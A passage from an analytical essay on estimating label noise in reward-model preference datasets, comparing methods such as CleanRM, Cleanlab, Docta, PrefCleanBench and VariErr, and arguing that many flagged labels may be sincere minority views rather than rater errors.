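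For each response $x$, let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that a latently positive label is recorded as negative, and $\nu(x)$ the probability of the reverse error. If $r^*$ is the latent label and $r$ the recorded one, coded as 1 or 0, then

$$P(r=1 \mid x) = \bigl(1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)\bigr)\,P(r^*=1 \mid x) + \nu(x)$$

A small neural network guesses the two error rates for every response. CleanRM uses them to correct the recorded label:

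$$\hat r^* = \frac{r-\nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}$$

CleanRM then compares the corrected labels with the trusted ones. It uses optimal transport to match the two sets so that the total difference in text and label between matched items is as small as possible. The network adjusts its estimated error rates to reduce this total, so that corrected labels come to resemble trusted labels on similar responses. Finally, CleanRM trains a reward model with a loss function that compensates for the estimated errors.

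On the company's original safety ratings, the estimated noise rate would depend on where the trusted labels came from. If "unsafe" is coded as 1 and the trusted labels record the majority view, all trusted labels on kind A are 1, but only 80% of the ordinary ones are. An error rate of $\mu = 0.2$ accounts for this difference, because correcting for it turns each recorded 1 into 1.25, which raises the average from 0.8 to 1. The same reasoning gives $\nu = 0.1$ for kind B and an overall noise rate of 15%. If experts labeled the trusted set under the stricter guidelines from the first section, which class both kinds as unsafe, the noise rate would be 55%. If the trusted labels were the sincere answers of other members of the public, they would have the same distribution as the ordinary ratings, so there would be nothing to correct.

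CleanRM thus makes the company choose a target, which is an advantage over methods with an unstated target. But its developers don't always treat the target as a choice. In one of their examples, one response offers concrete help and the other offers empathy. They say both are appropriate and neither quality is always more important. Yet they suppose that the true preference is for the practical response, so they count a vote for the empathetic one as noise.

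Pan and colleagues took the original labels of three datasets as the truth, kept 5% as the trusted set and flipped some of the others. They made the flip probability vary between responses, and CleanRM did much better than a version with a single noise rate for all responses. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained 34% of the variation in the original labels with CleanRM and 10% with the single-rate version. This shows that CleanRM can handle uneven noise when the trusted labels are correct by construction.

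### One dataset, six estimates

Estimates for HH-RLHF range from about 5% to 39%:

| Source | What was compared | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole pairs about harm, flagged by Docta | 5.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same pairs split into single conversations, flagged by Docta | 15.11% |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole pairs on which ten reward models favored the rejected response | about 25% |
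| Gao and colleagues, citing earlier work | AI judges' preferences that differ from the ground truth | 27.9–30.9% |
| Bai and colleagues | Pairs on which researchers and raters disagreed | about 37% |
| Pan and colleagues | Labels flagged by Cleanlab | 38.97% |

The last figure comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, an earlier 2026 paper by Pan, Yang and colleagues, several of whom also developed CleanRM. They ran Cleanlab, the software for confident learning, on five datasets and divided the number of flagged labels by the total.

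Some of the spread in the table comes from the choice of data. Docta's 5.4% covers only the part of HH-RLHF about harm, while Wang and colleagues used a training set that also includes pairs about helpfulness. The methods also set different thresholds. Wang and colleagues counted every pair with a negative average gap, even if it was barely below zero, while Docta flags conservatively and Cleanlab uses relative thresholds. The models differ too, since Docta uses a general-purpose encoder, whereas the ten reward models were trained to predict these preferences.

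Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. The best evidence concerns format, because Zhu and colleagues tested the same preferences as whole pairs and as separate conversations. For the whole pairs, they joined the two conversations into one text and recorded which was more harmful. Splitting the pairs nearly tripled the share of flagged labels and made the labels much harder to predict. BERT, a small language model, predicted 49.72% of the split labels correctly, while Llama 2 predicted 63.74% of the whole-pair labels correctly. Llama 2 is a much stronger model, but GPT-2 also did no better than chance on the split data, and both small models were right at least 86% of the time on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF.

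### Cleanlab's rates for five datasets

Format may also explain the most puzzling feature of Pan and colleagues' estimates, which is that two of the five rates are many times higher than the rest:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels checked | Flagged | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
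| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues take the table as evidence that noise is widespread and sometimes severe. But careless raters probably don't explain the difference between 6% and 39%, because HelpSteer's labels also come from people and have one of the lowest rates.

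A more likely reason is that each response in the first three datasets has a rating on a fixed scale. HelpSteer has helpfulness scores from 0 to 4, UltraFeedback has overall scores from 1 to 10, and PKU-SafeRLHF has severity levels from 0 to 3. Pan and colleagues converted these scores into two classes, using the mean as the cutoff according to the main text and the median according to the appendix. HH-RLHF has no such ratings, only a record of which response people preferred. SHP's preferences come from Reddit vote scores, which also depend on how many people saw each comment. Pan and colleagues' method requires a label for every response, and they don't explain how they obtained one for these two datasets.

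Pan and colleagues seem to have split every HH-RLHF pair in two, labeling the preferred response as good and the other as bad. The paper doesn't confirm this, which is inferred from the method's format and the number of labels. Half of the 321,600 labels is 160,800, and Gao and colleagues report about 161,000 training pairs for the Anthropic data.

Splitting each pair into separately labeled responses would make the labels hard to predict even if every vote were sincere and careful, because whether a response won depends on its competitor, which the model wouldn't see. A reward model's scores don't solve this. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so raising the scores of all responses to one prompt by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. Preference pairs therefore don't determine how responses to different prompts compare,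 and they can't supply a cutoff between good and bad.

If the company paired its responses within each kind, so that blunt drug advice was compared only with other blunt drug advice, every response would have a 50% chance of winning, whatever its text. After a split, a classifier's predictions would be near 50% and contradict about half of the labels, and Cleanlab could report a noise rate near 50% even if the data contained no errors.

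SHP's 47.77% is close to that limit. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward model that compared whole SHP pairs had a noise rate of only 26.3%. This fits the idea that Pan and colleagues split the SHP pairs too. However, the count of 355,456 doesn't independently confirm this, and they could have applied a cutoff to the vote scores instead. The HH-RLHF rate is further from 50%, so something in the single responses must have helped a classifier predict the winner. For example, responses that refuse a dangerous request may usually win.

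Low rates require as much caution as high ones. A label is easy to predict if the question is easy or the labeler is consistent, even if the labeler is a language model that always makes the same mistake. Reducing the scores to two classes also hides any disagreement that doesn't cross the cutoff. PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest rate, 1.44%, yet Ji and colleagues found that their raters agreed with the researchers only 83.8% of the time.

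Pan and colleagues nevertheless use the low rates to justify treating the first three datasets as reliable ground truth in their experiments. They also use Cleanlab's estimate to decide how much of the training data their method, SelectiveRM, should ignore. SelectiveRM drops the labels that fit worst with the model's predictions for similar texts. On the company's 1,000 safety ratings, it would be set to drop 15%, most likely the minority views. On SHP, using the rate above, it would drop almost half the dataset.

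### Where "20–40% noise" comes from

Papers on preference data often give a noise rate of 20% to 40%. Cao and colleagues, for example, write that this share of the pairs in modern datasets may be "corrupted or inconsistent", and cite Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues didn't measure the range themselves. They collected results from earlier papers, which can be grouped by whose preferences were being tested:

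| Source of the preferences | Datasets | Reported noise rates |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| AI judges | Five, including MT-Bench and Anthropic's data | 15–41.9% |
| Reward models | Four, including SHP | 21.3–36.8% |

Only the first row is about people, and it covers a single dataset of test questions for chatbots. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of experts. The rate of 19% to 37% therefore includes differences of opinion as well as mistakes, as does the 37% disagreement in Bai and colleagues' study.

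The other two rows measure how often models fail to predict human preferences. Researchers normally test a reward model by counting how many recorded preferences it predicts, which treats the human votes as correct. A noise rate of 26.3% for SHP therefore means that the reward model disagreed with about a quarter of the votes. It doesn't measure how many of those votes were mistakes. Later papers nevertheless treat the range as an estimate of how much of the human data is corrupted.

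Robotics research shows how much a label noise rate depends on the standard used to check the labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with a known reward function on Adroit, a set of simulated tasks for a robotic hand. On two versions of a pen task, the preferences contradicted the reward function 60% and 55% of the time, and the paper counts these contradictions as label noise. Raters who clicked at random would contradict it only about 50% of the time, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation for the 60%. The raters may have been judging something the reward function doesn't measure, such as how natural the movement looked.

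In Gao and colleagues' own simulations, sincere votes can produce a noise rate of 20% to 40% without any mistakes. One simulated rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the score gap divided by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary formula, and higher temperatures make the votes more random. Gao and colleagues count every vote for the lower-scored response as noise and report the temperature needed to reach each noise rate. For the chatbot replies, a temperature of 0.75 gives 25% noise and 1.06 gives 30%. For the summaries, 0.9 gives 20% and 1.25 gives 25%. By interpolation, the ordinary formula gives a noise rate of about 29% for the replies and 21% for the summaries.

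## Testing a noise detector when there is nothing to check it against

When different methods' estimates of the noise rate in one dataset range from 5% to 39%, researchers would normally compare each method's flags with a gold standard. Subjective ratings don't have one, so researchers have to use substitutes. They can plant errors and count how many a detector finds, train a model on the cleaned data and see whether the model performs better, score models on test labels that the detector has cleaned, or ask someone new to judge the flagged items.

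### Planted errors

*Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains that nobody can measure how well a detector works without knowing which labels are wrong. Researchers can plant errors by changing some labels on purpose and recording which ones they changed. According to *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark for label-cleaning methods, most studies either plant errors or ask experts to recheck flagged items, and planting is much more common.

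Suppose the hypothetical company tests a detector by flipping 10% of its 1,000 ratings at random. Kind A then has 370 "unsafe" ratings and 130 "safe" ones, and kind B has 90 "unsafe" and 410 "safe". With a perfect model, confident learning flags the 130 and the 90, or 220 in total. These include 85 of the 100 planted flips. It misses the other 15 because they turned a minority rating into a majority one. Judged by the company's record of which ratings it flipped, the detector found 85% of the errors, and 39% of its flags were correct.

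The company would get the same scores if the original minority ratings had all been slips. All 220 flags would then mark wrong labels, whereas 135 of them fall on sincere ratings in the population where nobody errs. A test with planted errors can't distinguish these cases, because the company knows only about the errors it planted.

The results also depend on how many errors the researchers plant. Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct labels. If 20% of all labels are wrong, 82% of the labels it flags are errors, but that share falls to 49% if only 5% of all labels are wrong. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* flips 20% of the labels in seven tabular datasets. It also assumes that whoever reviews a flagged item restores the true label, though it acknowledges that real reviewers can introduce new errors. This assumption may not hold for subjective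 ratings, because an item may have no true label.

### Why random flips are easier to find than real errors

A random flip does not depend on an item's content, so it usually conflicts with the labels of similar items. Pan and colleagues used such flips to test SelectiveRM, their method for ignoring suspect labels. In their main experiment, they flipped each training label with 20% probability, regardless of the text. They left the test labels unchanged and treated them as correct.

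When 20% of labels are flipped, about eight of a response's ten nearest neighbors keep their original labels, so a flipped label tends to stand out. Under these conditions, a reward model trained with SelectiveRM explained 31% of the variation in HelpSteer's test labels, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But Pan and colleagues expect real errors to be more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, and they warn that SelectiveRM may fail when errors follow patterns that resemble correct labels. They evaluated the reward model's predictions and the safety of language models trained with it, but not how accurately SelectiveRM identified the flipped labels.

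In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) compared random label flips with more realistic errors on a dataset of tweets. They measured a model's loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. Random flips had distinctly higher losses than clean labels, but the losses for human errors and clean labels overlapped heavily. Human errors depend on the text, so a model can learn to predict them.

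Chong and colleagues built their realistic errors from disagreements between raters. This makes the test harder, but it also counts dissent as error, so a detector that did not flag sincere minority views would score lower.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, show how much patterned errors can hurt. They trained a small language model on HH-RLHF after flipping some preferences, either at random or according to the length of the responses, which made shorter responses appear better. They compared three training methods. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and Dr. DPO is a version designed to withstand noise. Their own method, GAPO, slightly perturbs the model in a direction that weakens its preferences on average, then gives less weight to the pairs whose preferences weaken most. The table shows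 how often each trained model favored the preferred response in the test set:

| Preferences flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 20%, by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 40%, by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Flipping a fifth of the preferences at random barely affected ordinary DPO. Flipping the same number based on length lowered its score by 9 points, and Dr. DPO scored even lower. Random flips have no consistent pattern, so they partly cancel out, whereas length-dependent flips teach the model a false rule. A detector that relies on such a model would rate the flipped preferences as plausible.

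Length-dependent flips are more realistic than random ones, but they bring back the original problem of telling errors from real preferences, because people who sincerely prefer short answers would produce much the same pattern in the data. The researchers can count the flips as errors only because they introduced them.

GAPO's results also show that a training method can handle errors without identifying them. In a separate run, Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of pairs at random. Only 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, so about 70% of flags based on low weights would be false. Cho and colleagues warn against reading the weights this way.

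### Training on the cleaned data

A company that wants a better model could test whether cleaning the data helps, without determining which labels are wrong. Yeh and Li (2025) did this for preference data in *Clean First, Align Later*, using a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer. In the main experiment, they used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each cleaned dataset and on each original.

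The methods fall into three groups:

- GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method treats a preference as wrong if the rejected response gets the higher score.
- Reward models do the scoring. One version trains eight of them on the dataset itself and targets the pairs with the lowest average gap, much as Wang and colleagues did. Others use a committee of six publicly available reward models and target pairs on which all of them, or more than half, favor the rejected response.
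- Simple rules select pairs by the complexity or variety of their prompts, or by how much a prompt helps a language model predict the response.

Most methods that identify suspect preferences come in two versions, one that removes the pairs and one that reverses them. Yeh and Li then scored the trained models in two ways. GPT-4o compared their answers to 200 test prompts with those of the model trained on the original data, which gave the share of wins and ties. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning also scored the answers. These are the average reward scores for some of the methods:

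| Dataset | No cleaning | GPT-4o, remove | Committee majority, remove | Committee majority, reverse | Most complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.11 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.72 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 7.03 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that the committee's majority rejected gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Removing pairs generally worked better than reversing their preferences, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing the same pairs halved the score. If most of those preferences had been the wrong way round, reversing them should have helped.

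Yeh and Li examined 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the committee had rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the recorded preferences were correct. Removing these pairs can improve a model without correcting any rating errors.

The method in the last column of the table shows the same thing. It keeps the roughly 6,000 most complex prompts and doesn't use the rater's preference between responses, so it can't detect a wrong preference. On HH-RLHF it discards about 96% of the training pairs. Yet with GPT-4o as the judge, it had the highest share of wins and ties of any method on both HH-RLHF (76%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (78%).

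Those percentages come from 200 prompts, so a figure near 75% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Ties count in the model's favor, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. The percentages can also conflict with average reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained on reversed preferences won or tied 55% of the time even though its average reward had halved.

Yeh and Li also varied the share of pairs they removed and concluded that removing 20% to 30% works best, which they say matches the known amount of noise in HH-RLHF. The evidence for this match is weak. When they removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of HH-RLHF by reward gap, the average rewards were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, with no clear trend. On UltraFeedback, the average reward fell each time they removed a larger share and was always lower than without cleaning.

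Any downstream test also depends on the judge's preferences. GPT-4o both cleaned the data and judged the results, but it showed little favoritism. It judged that the models trained after it had removed pairs won or tied only 49% of the time on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. The reward-model committee is a bigger concern. If public reward models have similar preferences, a model trained without the pairs that six of them reject will produce answers that a seventh scores highly. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models and got similar results, but one of those belongs to the same series as a committee member.

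PrefCleanBench can still help a developer choose a cleaning method if the judges favor the qualities the developer wants in a response. It can't measure how many errors a method finds or how many of its flags are false, because no ground truth exists for the preferences. Yeh and Li acknowledge this and call for a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels.

### High scores from corrupted labels

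A good downstream score is also weak evidence that the labels are good. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, whose raters had compared two responses on a seven-point scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They corrupted the training labels, either moving them one level up or down or replacing them with a random level. They measured how often each reward model ranked the better response higher on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

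The second column is a calculation from the design. It gives the share of preferences that end up favoring the other response:

| Corruption | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| Half moved one level | 0% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| All moved one level | 0% | 84.6% | 64.7% |
| 25% random | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% random | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
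| 75% random | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| All random | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Moving labels by one level made almost no difference, even across the whole dataset. Afsharrad and colleagues credit their training method, which learns where the boundaries between levels lie. A simpler explanation is that a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, and both benchmarks test only which response ranks higher.

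Random replacement does more damage, but replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of preferences, because a random level falls on the original side of the scale three times in seven. Scores fell by 8.6 points on RewardBench and 2.5 on RM-Bench. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the RM-Bench score didn't fall.

These scores also vary for reasons unrelated to label quality. Moving 75% of labels by one level gave a score of 80.8% on RewardBench, while moving all of them gave 84.6%. More corruption shouldn't help, so a difference of about 4 points between two models may be chance. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random lowered the score by about the same amount. So even if a detector removed every error from a dataset in which one preference in ten is reversed, a single pair of training runs might not show any improvement.

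### Test labels cleaned by the same tool

Researchers can also clean the test data. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to predict which of two conversations in Anthropic's Harmless data was more harmful. It was correct 63.74% of the time when trained on the raw preferences and 70.32% of the time when trained on preferences that Docta had cleaned.

For these two figures, the first model was scored on raw test labels and the second on test labels that Docta had cleaned. Zhu and colleagues also scored both models on only the test items where the raw and cleaned labels agree, which they call consensus data. On those items, cleaning the training data raised accuracy by only about 2 points, from 70.16% to 72.21%. The model trained on raw labels gained more than 6 points just from being scored on the consensus data instead of the raw test labels.

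They ran the same comparison with BERT on single conversations:

| Dataset | Raw training, raw test | Cleaned training, cleaned test | Raw training, consensus test | Cleaned training, consensus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 88.44% | 92.14% | 91.64% | 92.05% |
| SafeRLHF | 86.04% | 91.38% | 90.22% | 91.28% |
| Red-Team | 79.26% | 82.13% | 82.12% | 82.88% |
| Harmless, split pairs | 49.72% | 68.81% | 48.01% | 63.16% |

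On the first three datasets, gains of 3 to 5 points shrink to about 1 point or less on the consensus data.

In the invented population, the whole gain comes from changing the test labels. Suppose the company collects another 1,000 ratings for testing. A classifier trained on the raw ratings and one trained on the cleaned ratings both predict "unsafe" for kind A and "safe" for kind B, so both match 85% of the raw test ratings. If Docta then changes the 150 minority ratings in the test set, both match 100%. Testing the first classifier on raw ratings and the second on cleaned ratings would show a gain of 15 points, although the two make identical predictions.

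The argument for cleaning is circular here. Docta makes labels agree with those of similar texts, which makes them easier to predict from the text. The higher accuracy then serves as evidence that the changes were right, but accuracy would also rise if Docta had overwritten sincere minority views.

Zhu and colleagues introduced the consensus test to avoid this bias, and it is the fairer comparison because both models are tested on the same labels. But Docta still selects which items to leave out. In the invented population, the consensus data would contain 850 ratings and no minority views. A model that predicts with certainty that everyone finds kind A unsafe would fit those ratings better than one that correctly predicts that 80% do, so it would score higher despite missing the minority view.

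The split Harmless pairs are the exception in the table, with a gain of 15 points even on consensus data. Some of that gain may be real, since raters may usually prefer refusals. But if Docta cleaned the training and test data together, the cleaning would have pushed similar examples in the two sets toward the same label, which could make even random labels partly predictable. Scoring both models on the raw test labels would help show how much of the gain is real, but the published tables don't include that comparison.

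### Asking someone new

The remaining option is to have people or a language model judge the items again. Zhu and colleagues did this for the toxicity labels in Civil Comments. They took 1,000 comments that Docta had flagged and 1,000 random comments it had not flagged, and in-house workers relabeled those where Docta disagreed with the recorded label. On this test set, BERT's F1 score was 47.33% after training on raw labels and 53.89% after training on cleaned ones. GPT-2's rose from 41.27% to 55.16%. They also used ChatGPT to settle the disagreements across the full test set, and both models again did better with cleaned training data.

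This is better evidence than test labels from Docta alone, because the workers could reject its suggestions. But Zhu and colleagues report only how well the trained models did, not how many flags the workers confirmed. The workers also didn't review the 1,000 unflagged comments, so the check couldn't find errors that Docta had missed. The ImageNet audit showed that a detector can miss most errors.

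The new judgments also depend on who makes them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the original labels cost about two million dollars, with ten judgments per comment. In-house workers then upheld or overruled labels that summarized the views of many raters. A trained worker may well be the better judge of a question about written guidelines, but if the question is what the public finds toxic, a few employees are a worse sample than the raters they are checking.

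In the invented population, such a check looks convincing even though nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a new, randomly chosen person judges each of the 150 flagged ratings. Of the 100 "safe" ratings of kind A, 80 would be judged "unsafe", and of the 50 "unsafe" ratings of kind B, 45 would be judged "safe". The check would therefore confirm 125 of the 150 flags, or 83%, while new judges would disagree with only 15% of the unflagged ratings. A majority vote of five new judges per item would confirm about 96% of the flags, and a language model that always gave the population's majority answer would confirm all of them.

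Adding judges to a majority vote therefore makes false flags look more credible. The split between judges is more informative. If the original minority ratings were slips, a careful new panel would be nearly unanimous about every response. If they were sincere, about 20% of the panel would call kind A safe and 10% would call kind B unsafe. A company that records every new judgment can learn whether a question divides careful people, but not whether a particular minority rating was sincere.

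## Using raters' reasons to separate error from disagreement

Only the original rater can say why they gave a rating, and a sentence of explanation might separate sincere minority views from slips. In the invented population, people who call blunt drug advice "safe" would write that adults can decide for themselves. Someone who meant "unsafe" but hit the wrong button would notice the slip or describe a danger that contradicts the "safe" label.

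### VariErr: explain a label, then review the explanation

Weber-Genzel and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure and used it to build a dataset, VariErr. Four raters, at least three with training in linguistics, labeled 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. For each item, they read a premise and decided whether a second statement must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

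In the first round, four raters could choose more than one label for an item, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the pairs for each item, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They made 7,732 judgments, including judgments of their own earlier explanations.

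A label counts as an error if none of the raters who gave it approved their own explanation in the second round. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement to check is that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neutral" because the premise gives no maximum price, and both later approved their explanations. A third chose "contradiction" because the premise mentions cents, not $5, and a fourth chose "entailment". The third and fourth raters later rejected their own explanations, so "contradiction" and "entailment" count as errors.

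The raters gave 878 labels in the first round, counting each label once per item, and 129 of them (14.7%) were errors. Raters withdrew a quarter of the "contradiction" labels but only 6% of the "neutral" ones. The average item had 1.76 distinct labels before the review and 1.50 after, so most of the variation remained.

The error rate depends on who reviews the explanations. Two of the other three raters accepted the "contradiction" explanation that the rater who wrote it had rejected. Overall, though, the other raters were stricter than those judging their own explanations. If a label counted as valid only when at least two of the other raters approved an explanation for it, 236 labels (27%) would be errors.

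The rule also misses some slips. If one rater picks "neutral" by accident and another picks it on purpose, the label still counts as valid. But raters saw everyone's explanations before judging their own, so some of the 129 errors may be cases where a rater changed their mind after reading a better argument.

Chew and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that raters differed greatly in how often they rejected their own explanations, while the item made almost no difference. In their model, a typical rater rejects about 7% of their own explanations. A rater one standard deviation more self-critical rejects about 21%, and a rater one standard deviation less self-critical rejects about 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four raters, but they show that self-review makes a rater who seldom admits mistakes look reliable.

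They also found that the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds that raters later rejected their own labels were about a third lower. Raters were thus most likely to stand by their labels on the items where majority voting would count the most labels as errors.

This procedure would give the correct error rate of zero for the invented population if all raters stood by their sincere answers. However, it takes a lot of time. Each VariErr rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, a combined total of roughly 20 minutes per item for the four raters.

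### How well detectors, GPT-4 and people found the errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether other methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspect. Average precision, the main score, is higher when more of the errors are near the top.

| Method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 21 |
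| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7% | 18 |
| Datamaps | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Votes of the four raters | 40.8% | 42 |
| Approvals from the other three raters | 46.5% | 47 |

The researchers didn't test confident learning, but they did test Datamaps, which is also based on a classifier's confidence. Datamaps trains a classifier on the labels and flags any label whose average probability over the course of training is low. Metadata Archaeology uses the same probabilities but compares them with those of known errors. Neither method did much better than chance.

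Among the 100 labels it ranked most suspect, GPT-4 found almost as many errors as the other raters did. It had an advantage over the two detectors because it could read the explanations. Even so, at least 43 of those 100 labels were human label variation, meaning valid labels on items with more than one valid label.

Simple vote counts work well partly because of how an error is defined. A label counts as an error only if every rater who supported it later disowns it, which is much less likely for a label with three supporters than for a label with one. Still, votes and model confidence seem to contain different information. Ranking labels by the four raters' votes and breaking ties with Datamaps raised average precision to 50.4%, the best result of all.

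These model results date from 2024, and much stronger models now exist. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tested four open-weight models, which wrote and then scored their own explanations for every possible label. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached an average precision of 26.8%. That beats Datamaps but not GPT-4, although GPT-4 had the raters' explanations and the Llama model did not. All four models are also old as of late 2026, so the test is a poor guide to what current models could do.

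Zuo and colleagues also removed suspect labels and trained two small models to predict how 100 people would label other items. Removing the errors that raters had admitted lowered the F1 score of both models, in one case from 58% to 55%. Removing the labels that the language models rejected raised F1 in all 24 comparisons, but in 23 of them the predictions matched the distribution of the 100 people's answers less closely. Because the 100 people also made mistakes, and a model scores well here by predicting those mistakes, these results don't show that language models recognize a rater's mistakes better than the rater does.

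### Same words, different labels

Raters can also give a reason by highlighting words, which takes less time than writing a sentence. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used these highlights to test whether raters disagreed because some had misread the post.

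They looked at posts on which the raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and nobody chose "normal". These made up 43% of the test posts with any disagreement. For each pair of raters, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. If one rater highlights four words, another highlights five, and three are the same, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5.

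The words that raters highlighted had a mean overlap of 0.586 when the raters chose different labels and 0.568 when they chose the same label, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.770$). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. If misreading were the main cause of disagreement, we would expect less overlap between raters who disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that raters probably draw the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

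This is good evidence against one kind of error, in which raters base their labels on different parts of the post. But several other errors would leave the overlap unchanged:

- A rater who clicks the wrong label after reading carefully will highlight the same words as everyone else.
- So will a rater who has misunderstood the definition of hate speech.
- A slur stands out, so even someone who skims the post is likely to highlight it.
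- Two raters may mark the same slur when only one of them has noticed that the writer is using it about their own group.

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three raters per post, a two-to-one split could still mean that one rater misread the post. The overlap therefore supports different thresholds as a general explanation for disagreement, but it can't rule out error in any particular rating.

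### Why raters prefer different responses

For preference pairs, researchers have tried to infer raters' reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several ratings per pair. They called a pair divergent if raters favored opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and about 39% in MultiPref. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so a noise estimate based on it would miss many divergent pairs.

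The researchers read samples of divergent pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
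| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, so sincere raters could easily disagree about which was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes.

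That is plausible, but the researchers' categories couldn't have shown otherwise. The "errors" in the last row are errors in the responses, and no row covers raters' mistakes. If a rater clicked at random and happened to pick the longer response, the pair would probably go under "length". The researchers also assigned the causes without asking the raters, and agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.58 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

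Raters' own words would be a better source, and some datasets already include them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters justified each preference in a sentence or two. About 31% of the justifications contain words related to length, and 49% contain words related to correctness. So raters do cite length as a reason, although these figures cover all preferences, not just the disputed ones.

Zhang and colleagues also examined how reward models score pairs of responses that divide raters. The two scores should be close when raters are evenly split, but a model trained to predict HelpSteer2 scores put them almost as far apart when raters strongly preferred opposite responses (1.34 points on average) as when raters agreed on the better one (1.57 points). When most raters called the pair a tie, the average gap was 0.86 points.

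The researchers then used the size of the score gap to pick out divergent pairs. They measured success by the chance that a random divergent pair looks more divisive than a random pair with agreement. Ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%, where guessing would give 50%. This is a serious problem for the detectors that rely on score gaps, because they can misclassify a sincere minority vote on a divisive pair as a slip on an easy one.

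Models that predict a range of scores did better. In one version, each response has a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the difference between two scores follows a normal distribution:

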